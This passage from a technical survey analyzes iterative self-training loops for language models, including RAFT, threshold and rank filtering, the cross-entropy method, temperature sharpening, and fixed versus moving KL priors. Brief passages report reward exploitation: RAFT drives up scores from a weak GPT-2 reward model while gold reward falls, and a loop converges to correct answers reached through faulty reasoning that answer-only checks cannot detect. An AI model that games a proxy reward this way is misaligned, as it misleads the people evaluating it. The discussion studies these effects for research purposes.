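de Vries and colleagues want each update to be conservative, so their method also has a KL penalty and draws on outputs from several past policies, which slows the compounding. It matched GRPO and PPO on a box-pushing puzzle and on answering questions with a search tool.

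### RAFT

*RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks answers separately for each prompt. In each round of the language-model experiments, the current model wrote K answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then fine-tuned on the highest-reward answer to each. Only the order of the rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward would not change which answers are selected.

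Dong and colleagues argue for repeating the round instead of raising K. When the reward has a limited range, the average reward of the best of K answers exceeds that of a single answer by at most a constant times √(log K), so each increase in K adds less reward than the one before.

A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Its mean reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. The runs with K = 16 and K = 32 typically leveled off after 10 to 12 rounds, and those with K = 8 after 15 to 18.

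These gains are far smaller than the exact theory predicts. Fifteen exact rounds of best-of-8 would be equivalent to picking the best of about 35 trillion samples from the starting model. But the trained model's reward never reached 2.91, the reward from picking the best of eight samples, which is what one exact round would produce. The reward leveled off because fine-tuning transferred only part of the filter's selection to the model, not because the scores had stopped differing. The n^t formula describes the strength of the selection, and a real model may achieve only part of the improvement it implies.

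Even this weaker loop could exploit a poor reward. When Dong and colleagues used a reward model built on the small GPT-2, its scores kept rising or stayed near a fixed level, while scores from a larger reward model, used as the gold standard, rose at first and then fell substantially.

RAFT can also rank answers across prompts. The model writes one answer to each prompt, and the trainer keeps the best 1/K of the whole batch. This needs fewer samples, but Dong and colleagues mostly avoid it because their reward model was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so its scores are hard to compare across prompts. Under exact fit, ranking across prompts acts as a single threshold that applies to every prompt and rises each round.

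In translation, the choice between a fixed threshold and a rank-based filter seems to matter less. Gulcehre and colleagues tried a separate percentile cutoff for each source sentence and got results similar to those from one threshold for all sentences. Stricter percentiles worked better up to about the 90th, after which the gains became smaller.

### When scores tie

Ranking has no further effect once top-scoring outputs fill the kept fraction. The filter can then only discard some of these outputs at random, which leaves their proportions unchanged on average.

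If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a rank-based filter stops changing the policy once every answer is correct. Suppose the base model answers correctly 20% of the time and the trainer keeps the top half of the samples each round. Accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, then 80%, then 100%. The final policy is the base model conditioned on being correct, which a fixed filter for correct answers would have reached in one round. With a finely graded reward, the loop may continue until only one output is left.

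Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, applied RAFT to mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, where keeping the highest-scoring answers usually means keeping the correct ones. But when every sampled answer is wrong, they all tie for the best score, so a strict ranking would keep wrong answers, while a correctness filter would skip the prompt.

Xiong and colleagues tested how much such prompts matter in REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest gain in reward, while dropping prompts with only correct answers did little by itself. Dropping both kinds raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 24.2% to 28.5%, about the same as GRPO's 28.4%. REINFORCE with this reward trains against wrong answers, which a filtering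 loop never does, so the result is only indirect evidence that such a loop should skip these prompts.

### Rising thresholds and the cross-entropy method

A trainer can also raise the threshold on a schedule, as ReST does, which makes it easier to find enough samples. For example, if a threshold of 4 keeps 1% of the base model's answers, thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 in successive rounds might keep 40%, 25% and 10% of the current model's answers. These percentages also multiply to 1%.

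The *cross-entropy method*, which Rubinstein introduced in 1997 to estimate the probability of rare events, sets such a schedule automatically. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) describes how each round draws samples, ranks them, and refits the sampling distribution to the best-scoring fraction ρ, called the elite. For rare events, ρ is typically between 1% and 10%. The refit maximizes the likelihood of the elite samples, as the M-step does.

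The method has two versions. The version for rare events stops raising the threshold at a preset level and reweights the samples to correct for having drawn them from a changed distribution. The version for optimization has no preset limit and doesn't reweight the samples.

de Boer and colleagues demonstrate the first version on a small network whose five links have random lengths. They want to know how often the shortest route across it is at least 2 units long, which happens about 1.3 times in 100,000. With ρ = 0.1, the threshold started at 0.575 and reached 2 in the fifth round, where it stopped. The q^t formula predicts the same number, since 0.1^5 is one in 100,000.

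In the optimization example, the program searches for a hidden ten-bit string, given only the number of correct bits in each guess. The threshold rose from 7 to 9 to 10, and after three rounds the program produced only the correct string out of 1,024 possibilities.

With a finite number of samples, the version without a limit can narrow further than the exact theory predicts. *Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) reports a theorem by Costa and colleagues that, for problems of this kind, the search over bit strings converges to a single string with probability 1. So if several strings tie for the best score, at most one of them survives. The surviving string may not be one of the best, although small enough steps make it very likely that the search generates a best string along the way.

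A threshold can also rise or fall between rounds. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of training questions before each round to choose a threshold and sampling temperature that yield many good answers and a low share of bad ones. The method beat loops with fixed settings on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions, but it changes both settings at once, so the comparison does not show how much the threshold contributed. Lambert notes that the practical details of rejection sampling are poorly documented and that many of the choices are made by trial and error.

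### A mild quantilizer in every round

After t exact rounds of keeping the top fraction q, the policy is still a quantilizer of the base model, with fraction q^t. With q = 0.5, the probability of an output near the top doubles each round as long as it is low enough to do so, which matches the upper bounds of 2, 4, 8 and so on from the first section. For example, D's probability doubles six times before it reaches 100%.

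If D again does 100 units of damage and the other answers do none, the expected damage is 2 after one round of keeping the top half and 100 after seven rounds. With a fixed threshold of 3, the expected damage stays at 10.

A trainer can still limit the total strength of rank-based selection by choosing it in advance and dividing it among the rounds. For example, keeping the top 72% in each of seven rounds gives the guarantee of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, because 0.72^7 is about 0.1. The guarantee depends on stopping after the seventh round.

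A fixed threshold needs no such limit, but someone has to choose it in advance. If it is too low, the model barely improves, and if it is too high, few samples pass and selection is extreme from the first round. The same threshold can also be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. If half of the base model's answers to a prompt pass, filtering can at most double an answer's probability, but if one in a thousand passes, the probability can rise a thousandfold. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that a single threshold may leave harder sentences with no training data.

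The trainer can avoid this by measuring a separate cutoff for each prompt on the base model, such as the score that marks the top 10% of its samples, and keeping those cutoffs for every later round. Selection is then equally strong on all prompts and does not compound. The trainer needs enough base-model samples for each prompt to estimate the cutoff, and if the base model is almost always wrong on a prompt, wrong answers may pass that prompt's cutoff.

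The other drawback is that improvement ends with the first exact round. In the four-answer example, the model keeps answering C nine times out of ten, even if D is better. A trainer who sees the reward level off may want to raise the threshold. Doing this once is a limited step whose effect is easy to calculate, but doing it every time progress stops brings the compounding back. If each new threshold passes half of what the latest model writes, the policies are the same as those in the table for keeping the top half.

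## Why a right-or-wrong filter keeps changing the model after the first round

If fine-tuning fits the kept answers exactly, one round of filtering for correctness makes the model right every time, and later rounds have nothing left to change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, point out that real loops keep changing the model after the first round. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 55.9% on generated mathematics exercises and reached 61.3%, 67.3% and 70.4% after one, two and three rounds. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that gains also accumulated across rounds for code, using a strict pass/fail test and a fixed budget for collecting samples.

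The exact theory treats every prompt as a separate problem. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so it can improve on test problems it never trained on. It can reuse a reasoning step across many problems, and solving some problems can make others solvable. Many trainers also sample at a low temperature, which changes the model from round to round even without a reward.

### Reasoning steps that problems share

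*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes STaR without hints. It treats a solution as a chain of steps, such as 1+2+3+4, then 3+3+4, then 6+4, then 10. The model sees only the current line when it writes the next one, so if two problems both lead to 6+4, it continues them in the same way. Exact fit applies to each step separately, so the new probability of writing 10 after 6+4 is the share of kept solutions reaching 6+4, across all problems, in which 10 came next.

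The smallest example has two problems, two steps and two possible states at each step. Problem 1 should pass through state 1 and end in answer 1, and problem 2 should pass through state 2 and end in answer 2. The model takes the right step with probability (1 + δ)/2, so it chooses at random when δ = 0 and is always right when δ = 1.

With δ = 0.2, each step is right 60% of the time. A solution ends in the correct answer if both steps are right (probability 0.36) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel (probability 0.16). The model therefore reaches the correct answer 52% of the time, and 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69% of the kept solutions contain correct reasoning.

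A model that sees only the current state still makes mistakes for the next round to filter out. Of the kept solutions that pass through state 2, 69% belong to problem 2 and end in answer 2, while 31% belong to problem 1 and end in answer 1. The model learns to continue from state 2 in those proportions, whichever problem it is solving, so each step is now right 69% of the time. If the model could also see the original problem, it would now answer correctly every time, with faulty reasoning in 31% of its solutions, and the loop would stop because the filter would have nothing to remove.

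If p is the chance of a right step, one round changes it to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Substituting p = (1 + δ)/2 gives

δ′ = 2δ / (1 + δ²), with success rate (1 + δ²)/2

| Rounds | δ | Right step | Correct answer | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.997 | 99.8% | 99.7% | <0.001% |

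Each round squares the odds of a right step, taking them from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1, 26 and 657. A fixed weight on whole outputs would only multiply the odds by the same number each round. The filter never changes, but its effect compounds as fast as that of repeated best-of-2.

This also breaks the limit on how much a fixed filter can raise any output's probability. When the model fits whole outputs exactly, that limit is one over the base model's success rate, or 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9. With shared steps, the correct solution's probability rises from 0.36 to nearly 1, a factor of 2.8. The gap widens in larger problems. With three steps, eight states per step and the same δ, the limit would be 7.6, but the correct solution's probability can rise 37-fold.

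In this example, the extra change favors correct reasoning because the base model starts out better than chance. Chang and colleagues assume that δ is never negative, but the formula also works when it is. If the base model gets each step right only 40% of the time, two canceling errors are more common than two right steps, and the loop converges to a model that always gives the correct answer through faulty reasoning. A filter that checks only final answers would give this model the same score as one that reasons correctly.

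### Longer chains and steps at chance

The general theorem covers N steps with M states each. At δ = 0 the model picks among the M states at random, and at δ = 1 it always picks the right one. The steps can start with different values of δ, and one round changes step n as follows:

1 − δ′_n = (1 − δ_n) · (1 − product of the other steps' δ) / (1 + (M − 1) · product of all δ)

In each round, the error rate of each reasoning step shrinks by a factor that depends on how reliable the other steps are. If every step starts above chance, they all improve in every round and converge to perfect reasoning.

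If exactly one step starts at chance, the first round improves only that step, and then all of them improve. In the first round, the final answer is equally likely to be correct whatever happens at the other steps, so the filter provides no information about them. It does provide information about the guessed step, because the other steps are better than chance. If two or more steps start at chance, the filter provides no information about any step, so nothing ever changes.

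When a model is only slightly better than chance at each step, a round of filtering improves it very little on a long chain. In a ten-step chain with two states per step, one round reduces each shortfall by less than one part in a million if δ = 0.2 throughout, and by about 22% if δ = 0.8. This may explain why STaR could not get started with GPT-2.

Chang and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-2, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini. The tasks included converting small numbers to binary and interleaving two strings of binary digits. They reset each model's weights, trained it on noisy solutions to give it roughly the intended δ, and then let it see only the previous step. The share of correct answers rose from round to round, and faulty reasoning became rarer in the training data. GPT-2 became nearly perfect even when it started at chance on one step.

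The models improved faster than the theorem predicts because they gave common steps even more probability than those steps had in the training data. The prediction for two steps at chance was only partly right. GPT-2 did not come close to perfect accuracy, but its success rate rose and the steps that started above chance kept improving, whereas an exact fit to the training data would have left both unchanged.

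These experiments enforce the most important assumption, which an ordinary language model need not satisfy because it can see the whole problem while it writes. Chang and colleagues work through the two-step example for such a model and find that the training data is the same in every round, so the faulty solutions never disappear. They argue that real models come close to the step-by-step case because they rely mostly on recent steps. This is plausible for arithmetic, where each line contains everything the next one needs, but less so for an argument that keeps referring back to the question.

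### Solving one problem makes another solvable

In STaR without hints, an unsolved problem can join the training set only if training on other problems makes it solvable. Many problems never joined, and Zelikman and colleagues ended up training on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and only 25.0% of the GSM8K questions. Training also transferred to unseen problems in their addition experiment, which used hints. After they added longer sums to training, the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, although it had never trained on any that long.

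In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on adding numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers together with the earlier data. Nobody checked the answers, yet the model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. A similar loop extended string copying from 10 characters to more than 120.

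Multiplication and maze solving did need a filter, because otherwise mistakes in one round led to more mistakes in the next. Filtering by answer length or majority vote was enough to prevent this. On some tasks, progress accelerated over the rounds. These experiments used prompts that became harder on a schedule, so they show how far transfer can go under favorable conditions. A loop with a fixed set of prompts may gain much less.

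Transfer also affects how much data the trainer collects. A better model produces more correct answers from the same number of questions, and the larger training set improves the next model. Liu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Leaving out a small correction, if V_t is the success rate after t rounds and the trainer samples one answer to each of n questions, then with high probability

V_{t+1} ≥ 1 − γ − K / √(n·V_t)

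γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and K depends on the model and how certain the guarantee has to be. The product n·V_t is roughly the number of answers that pass the filter. Suppose γ = 0 and K/√n = 0.3. If the success rate starts at 30%, the guarantee rises to 45%, 55% and 60% over the next three rounds, and levels off at about 62%. If the success rate starts below about 11%, the guarantee falls. The guarantee is a lower bound, so a real loop could do better.

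Their measurements show both patterns. DeepMind Mathematics is the set of generated exercises mentioned above, from which they used easy problems.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 2,400 questions per round | 27.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Same, 600 questions | 27.5 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Same, 2,400 questions, up to 16 attempts each | 27.5 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
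| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMind Mathematics | 55.9 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The loop barely helped the Llama model, which solved almost no questions at the start. It slightly harmed the largest Qwen model, which had very little left to learn. With only 600 questions, the first round did harm that the next two rounds could not fully undo.

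Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the problems. Moving from easy problems to hard ones over three rounds beat a constant mixture by 10.6 points on long sums and differences, but was 6.6 points worse on finding the nearest integer root. The order would not matter if prompts were independent, so there is clearly transfer between them, though it is hard to predict how much a given set of problems will benefit.

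### Sampling below temperature 1

The sampling temperature T controls how strongly a model favors its most probable outputs. At T = 1, the model samples from its own distribution. At lower temperatures, it raises the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, which makes likely outputs even more likely.

Suppose for now that this applies to whole answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model the sharpened distribution, and the next round sharpens it again. After t exact rounds with a correctness filter, the probability of each correct answer y is proportional to

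π_0(y)^((1/T)^t)

At T = 0.7, the exponent is 1.43 after one round, 2.9 after three and 35 after ten. If the base model writes one correct solution twice as often as another, the first becomes 7.5 times as likely as the second after three rounds and about 45 billion times as likely after ten, whereas at T = 1 it would stay twice as likely.

This change doesn't depend on how high the passing answers' rewards are. In the four-answer example, a threshold of 3 keeps C and D, and the base model writes C nine times as often as D. After three rounds at T = 0.7, C is about 600 times as likely as D, even though D has the higher reward. Each round moves the model further from the base model's distribution and toward the passing answers that the base model already wrote most often.

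Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of change *sharpening* and treat it as optimizing a reward the model supplies itself, the log of the base model's probability for an answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π_0(y)^(1 + 1/β). Ignoring the filter, one round at T = 0.7 corresponds to β = 2.3, three rounds to 0.52 and ten to 0.03. The penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, as it does under repeated best-of-n.

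Sharpening improves accuracy if the model's likelier answers are more often correct. This was true for every combination of model and task that Huang and colleagues examined in detail. They also drew 50 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest probability under the base model and fine-tuned on it, without checking whether it was correct. This raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model's greedy decoding. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat inflated.

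Choosing the most likely answer could also lower accuracy. Weak models sometimes assigned high probability to wrong answers. In other cases, the method favored short answers that left out useful reasoning, because a short answer's probability is the product of fewer token probabilities and so tends to be higher.

In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can give a different result from sharpening whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains the difference with two-token sequences. In a similar example, a model starts with *a* 45% of the time and always continues the same way. The other 55% of the time, it starts with *b* and chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those sequences has probability 27.5%. At T = 0.5, sharpening whole sequences raises the share that start with *a* to 57%, because the single most likely sequence starts with *a*.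 Sharpening token by token lowers that share to 40%, because it compares only the first tokens.

The exponents still multiply across rounds, but they apply to each choice of token, so without a filter the loop converges to the base model's greedy answer. That answer may not be the model's most probable one, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is whenever one answer has more than half the probability.

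In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test fairly directly whether temperatures multiply. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own unfiltered programs, varying both the temperature used to generate the training data and the temperature used to test the fine-tuned model. With everything else fixed, the product of the two temperatures accounted for about 75% of the variation in accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore passed on much of the first temperature to the new model, as the formula requires. The experiment covers only one round of training, so it is weaker evidence about what happens after ten.

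Accuracy peaked when the product was about 1.2, which flattens the distribution slightly, so the results also suggest that sharpening is not always what helps. The best settings combined a high training temperature with a rule that excluded unlikely tokens. With settings chosen for each model, the Qwen model's accuracy on a set of recent programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and its chance of solving a problem within five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. Since the training used no correctness check, a gain in a filtered loop is not by itself evidence that the filter caused it.

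Chang and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5 by default, and this low temperature probably explains part of the unexpectedly fast progress in their experiments. In the two-step example, sampling at that temperature squares the odds of a right step before the filter squares them again, so one round changes the odds as much as two rounds at T = 1. A low temperature can also improve steps that are already above chance when the filter provides no information about them. When Chang and colleagues raised the temperature, the models learned more slowly.

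A trainer could avoid this sharpening by sampling at temperature 1, but Zelikman and colleagues found even 0.5 and 0.7 too high. In the addition task, the model's written working gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

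## Updating from the last model or aiming at one fixed target

In most of the loops so far, each round reweights the latest model's answers, so the next round starts from a different distribution. A trainer can instead use the base model and the reward to define one target distribution and keep training toward it. For the four answers with weight exp(r), the first approach takes D to 94% in five rounds, while the second holds it at 9% however long training runs.

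### Two questions about one success

In both approaches, the trainer treats reward as evidence by pretending to have observed a success, as in the derivation of the loop. Here the probability of success is proportional to exp(r/β).

Bayesian inference asks which answer the base model probably gave, if its answer succeeded. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior

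π*(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The question is about one success, so one update answers it completely.

Expectation-maximization searches for the policy that makes success most probable. The policy is the unknown, like the coin biases in the earlier example, and the posterior over answers is only an intermediate result. Each round fits a policy to this posterior and uses it as the prior for the next round. The loop ends at a policy that always gives the best answer.

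The algebra is almost the same. Both methods choose the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r/β] − KL(q‖p)

where p is the prior. Inference leaves p at π_0. EM adds one line after each round:

p ← q

This line resets the KL term to zero, so the next round doesn't penalize the distance the policy has already moved. After t rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0·exp(t·r/β). Without the reset, every round would have the same target, π_0·exp(r/β).

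With a moving prior, the same evidence is counted again in every round. With β = 1, the reward favors D over C by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After five rounds the factor is e^5, or about 148, as if five independent judges had each preferred D. This would be a mistake when calculating a posterior, but it is a sound way to maximize success.

| β = 1 | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
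|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Fixed target, any number of rounds | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 1.82 |
| Moving prior, 2 rounds | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 3.05 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Moving prior, 5 rounds | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.25 | −0.31 |

The fixed target has the highest possible value in the last column. After two rounds, the moving prior already has a lower value there than the untrained base model, even though its mean reward is twice as high.

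The distinction matters only for graded weights, because under exact fit repeating a 0/1 filter changes nothing.

### The KL penalty as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply the first reading to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. The best policy for reward minus a KL penalty, derived earlier, is the posterior π*. A rearrangement that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also uses shows why training stops there:

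E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the left-hand side rises only when that policy gets closer to π*. Once the policy equals π*, further training can't improve it. In the example, ln Z is 1.82, the highest value in the table's last column.

In EM terms, this kind of training is one long E-step with no M-step. The model being trained is q, and the base model remains the prior.

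Korbak and colleagues object to maximizing reward alone because a language model should produce varied text and its probabilities carry useful information about its uncertainty. They admit that people may want only the single best output in translation or summarization. But they point out that even in these tasks, methods that use the whole distribution often find a better answer than the model's most probable one.

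They also see a practical benefit in deciding what the target should be separately from how to approximate it. If the trained model behaves badly, the trainer can ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it. A moving prior makes these two problems harder to tell apart, because an error in fitting one round changes the next round's target.

This view offers little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives similar results to stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence from the base model, the penalty can yield more proxy reward than early stopping, but no more true reward. A run that stops early also doesn't test whether the fixed target would have kept the policy from drifting further.

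### Sampling from the latest model while keeping the target fixed

A trainer can aim at a fixed target without sampling from the base model. Fitting the target means maximizing the log-probability of answers weighted by π_0(y)w(y), and this sum can be rewritten as an average over samples from π_t:

Σ π_0(y) w(y) log π(y) = Σ π_t(y) · [w(y) π_0(y) / π_t(y)] · log π(y)

Each sample gets the weight w·π_0/π_t instead of w. The ratio π_0/π_t is an *importance weight*, which corrects for the latest model giving that answer more or less often than the base model does. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so the trainer can calculate the ratio exactly.

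Once the policy has reached the fixed target at β = 1, it answers D 8.8 times as often as the base model does, so the correction divides D's weight by 8.8. All four answers then have the same corrected weight, 6.20, and another round leaves the policy unchanged. Without the correction, D would have twenty times the weight of A, and the next round would raise D's probability to 34%.

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when the current policy is far from the fixed target. Suppose a trainer runs five moving-prior rounds and then uses importance weights to return to the fixed target. The target gives answer A a probability of 26%, but the current policy produces it only about once in 58,000 samples. A batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains no A. If one appears, its weight is about 163,000 times that of a D. The estimate is right on average, but by a standard measure, about 4,100 of these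 samples provide only as much information as one sample from the target.

Long answers make this worse, because the importance weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the latest model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the base model does, the weight is about 1/145.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) studies a method built on this correction. In *distribution matching*, the trainer defines a target distribution and then trains the policy to match it. One target was GPT-2's distribution restricted to texts containing the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of its samples. Few early batches contain the word, but it becomes common as the policy improves, while the importance weights keep the target fixed.

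The method reduces the noise in two ways. It draws samples from an older policy and switches to the new one only when the new one is closer to the target. It also subtracts Z, the average of the corrected weights under the current policy, from those weights. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, but once the policy matches the target, it makes every sample's weight zero, so random differences between batches no longer change the model. With batches of 256, the method took about a million samples to get "amazing" into half of the texts. Without the subtraction, it never reached half.

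Across six tasks of this kind, REINFORCE quickly learned to satisfy the constraint but moved far from GPT-2 and lost much of its diversity. Adding a KL penalty limited the distance, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. Distribution matching stayed closer to GPT-2 and produced more varied texts. The KL penalty also has a fixed target, so having one doesn't guarantee that training will reach it smoothly.

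Distribution matching can also set the share of outputs with some property. One task was to have half of a model's biographies mention a woman. Suppose the base model does this 10% of the time. Giving those biographies a weight of 9 raises the share to 50%. If the new model then becomes the prior and the trainer applies the same weight to its samples without a correction, the share rises to 90%.

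### Which prior each method uses

A method's name or derivation may not show whether its prior is fixed. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, or MPO (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), uses two priors that both move every round, although "maximum a posteriori" in statistics usually means combining data with a fixed prior. The E-step multiplies the current policy by exp(Q/η), where Q is the expected return of an action, and the M-step adds a prior centered on the current parameters. The algorithm chooses η to keep the E-step within a set KL divergence of the current policy, which limits the change in each round but not the total over many rounds.

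Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) update the prior more slowly in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. The agent stores actions from recent policies in a buffer and trains on all of them, so the prior is a mixture of those policies. It weights each action by exp(A/β), where the *advantage* A is how much better the action did than the average in that situation. Peng and colleagues prefer training on this mixture to correcting old samples with importance weights, which would add noise. They also cap exp(A/β) to keep a few samples from dominating.

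The mixture slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the buffer kept equal amounts of data from every policy so far, five exact rounds on the four answers at β = 1 would take D to 66%, compared with 94% for a prior that follows the latest policy. Once the oldest data drops out of the buffer, the base model no longer has any direct influence.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) starts, like STaR, from data that lacks the reasoning. Its algorithm, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question. Each time a question comes up, the current model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the correct answer. The memory therefore approximates the posterior over rationales under a model that keeps changing. A model that solves a question 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to replace the stored rationale, so the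 memory can lag far behind the model on hard questions.

This keeps hard questions in training, whereas STaR drops them if its hint fails. TRICE also samples at temperature 1, so it avoids the sharpening described in the previous section. On GSM8K, it did better than both STaR and fine-tuning on human-written rationales. TRICE gives each rationale a weight of 0 or 1, so its moving prior would make no difference if the model could fit each question exactly and independently of the others.

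*BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for the E-step. A model is trained to write rationales for known correct answers, and its reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to the rationale and answer together. The M-step fine-tunes on these rationales. Because the reward comes from the current model, the prior would change over repeated rounds.

Zhong and colleagues prove that if the log-probability of success is a concave function of the parameters, the best of the first T rounds falls short of the maximum by at most a constant divided by T. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, and without it the guarantee covers only stationary points. The exact loop on the four answers has the same rate because each round adds ln(w_D/M_t) to the log-probability of D, where M_t is the mean weight, and that log-probability can rise by at most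 4.61. The amount added in each round is also that round's shortfall, so the average shortfall over T rounds is at most 4.61/T.

On GSM8K, BRiTE beat rejection sampling by 0.7 to 9.4 points on four models. These fine-tuning runs used one E-step and then one M-step, so the gains come from better rationales rather than from updating the prior.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies EM to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. In the E-step of the method, called DAV, a search tries several candidates at each denoising step and favors those with a higher predicted reward. The M-step trains the model on the results. The E-step target is the current model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the expected reward, so the target changes as the model is trained. A variant, DAV-KL, adds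 a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model.

| Method | Prior in each round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | Base model | exp(r/β) |
| Distribution matching | Base model | Chosen to fit the constraint |
| MPO | Latest policy | exp(Q/η) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Mixture of recent policies | exp(A/β), capped |
| TRICE | Latest policy, with a lag on hard questions | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
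| BRiTE, reasoning experiments | Latest policy | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| DAV | Latest policy | Exponential of expected reward |
| ReST-EM | Latest policy | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |

Singh and colleagues restart each ReST-EM fine-tune from the original model, but the prior still changes between iterations because the E-step reweights the latest policy.

### When each choice makes sense

A fixed target gives the base model's information a known weight. At β = 1, the base model makes A sixty times as likely as D, and the reward reduces this ratio to three. No answer's probability rises by more than a factor of 8.8, so by the same argument as for the quantilizer, the average of any non-negative cost rises by at most the same factor. Under the moving prior, D's probability has risen 94-fold after five rounds.

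A fixed target can still be far from the base model. Korbak and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to use the word "WikiLeaks", which it originally did in about one in 100,000 texts. The target for that task is about 11.5 nats from GPT-2, much farther than a policy that always answers D is from its base model. With a fixed target, the trainer chooses the distance, and extra training doesn't increase it.

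The case for the moving prior is strongest when the base model almost never gives the best answer. Suppose D started at one in a million and C's starting probability rose to make up the difference. At β = 1, the fixed target would raise D only to about one in 100,000. The moving prior would make D more common than C in the twelfth exact round. A fixed target with a much smaller β could reach the same policy, so in theory the moving prior reaches no policy that a fixed target can't. In practice, each round of the moving prior samples from a better model, which makes good answers easier to find. A trainer can also continue until the results are good enough, without choosing the right β in advance.

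Sometimes the starting policy also has little worth preserving. Advantage-weighted regression begins with a random policy, so nothing useful is lost when training moves away from it. A pretrained language model already contains most of what the trainer wants to keep, so forgetting does much more harm.

The DAV experiments show both sides of the trade-off. Lee and colleagues trained an image generator on 40 simple animal prompts to score well on an automatic measure of beauty. They also measured how much the images differed from one another and scored them with ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences.

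| | Beauty score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Search from the pretrained model (DAS) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV, without search | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Search from the DAV model | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

DAS, an existing search method, leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so its prior stays fixed. It raised the beauty score without reducing diversity. Searching from the model DAV trained scored almost two points higher, but the images were less varied and had lower ImageReward scores. The two searches use different algorithms, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

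Lee and colleagues also ran a version of DAV that kept training on samples from the first round's target. Its beauty score did not rise. This supports updating the target, but less strongly than it seems to, because the fixed-target version probably also had trouble fitting its samples. An exact fit to the first target should have raised the score once and then held it there.

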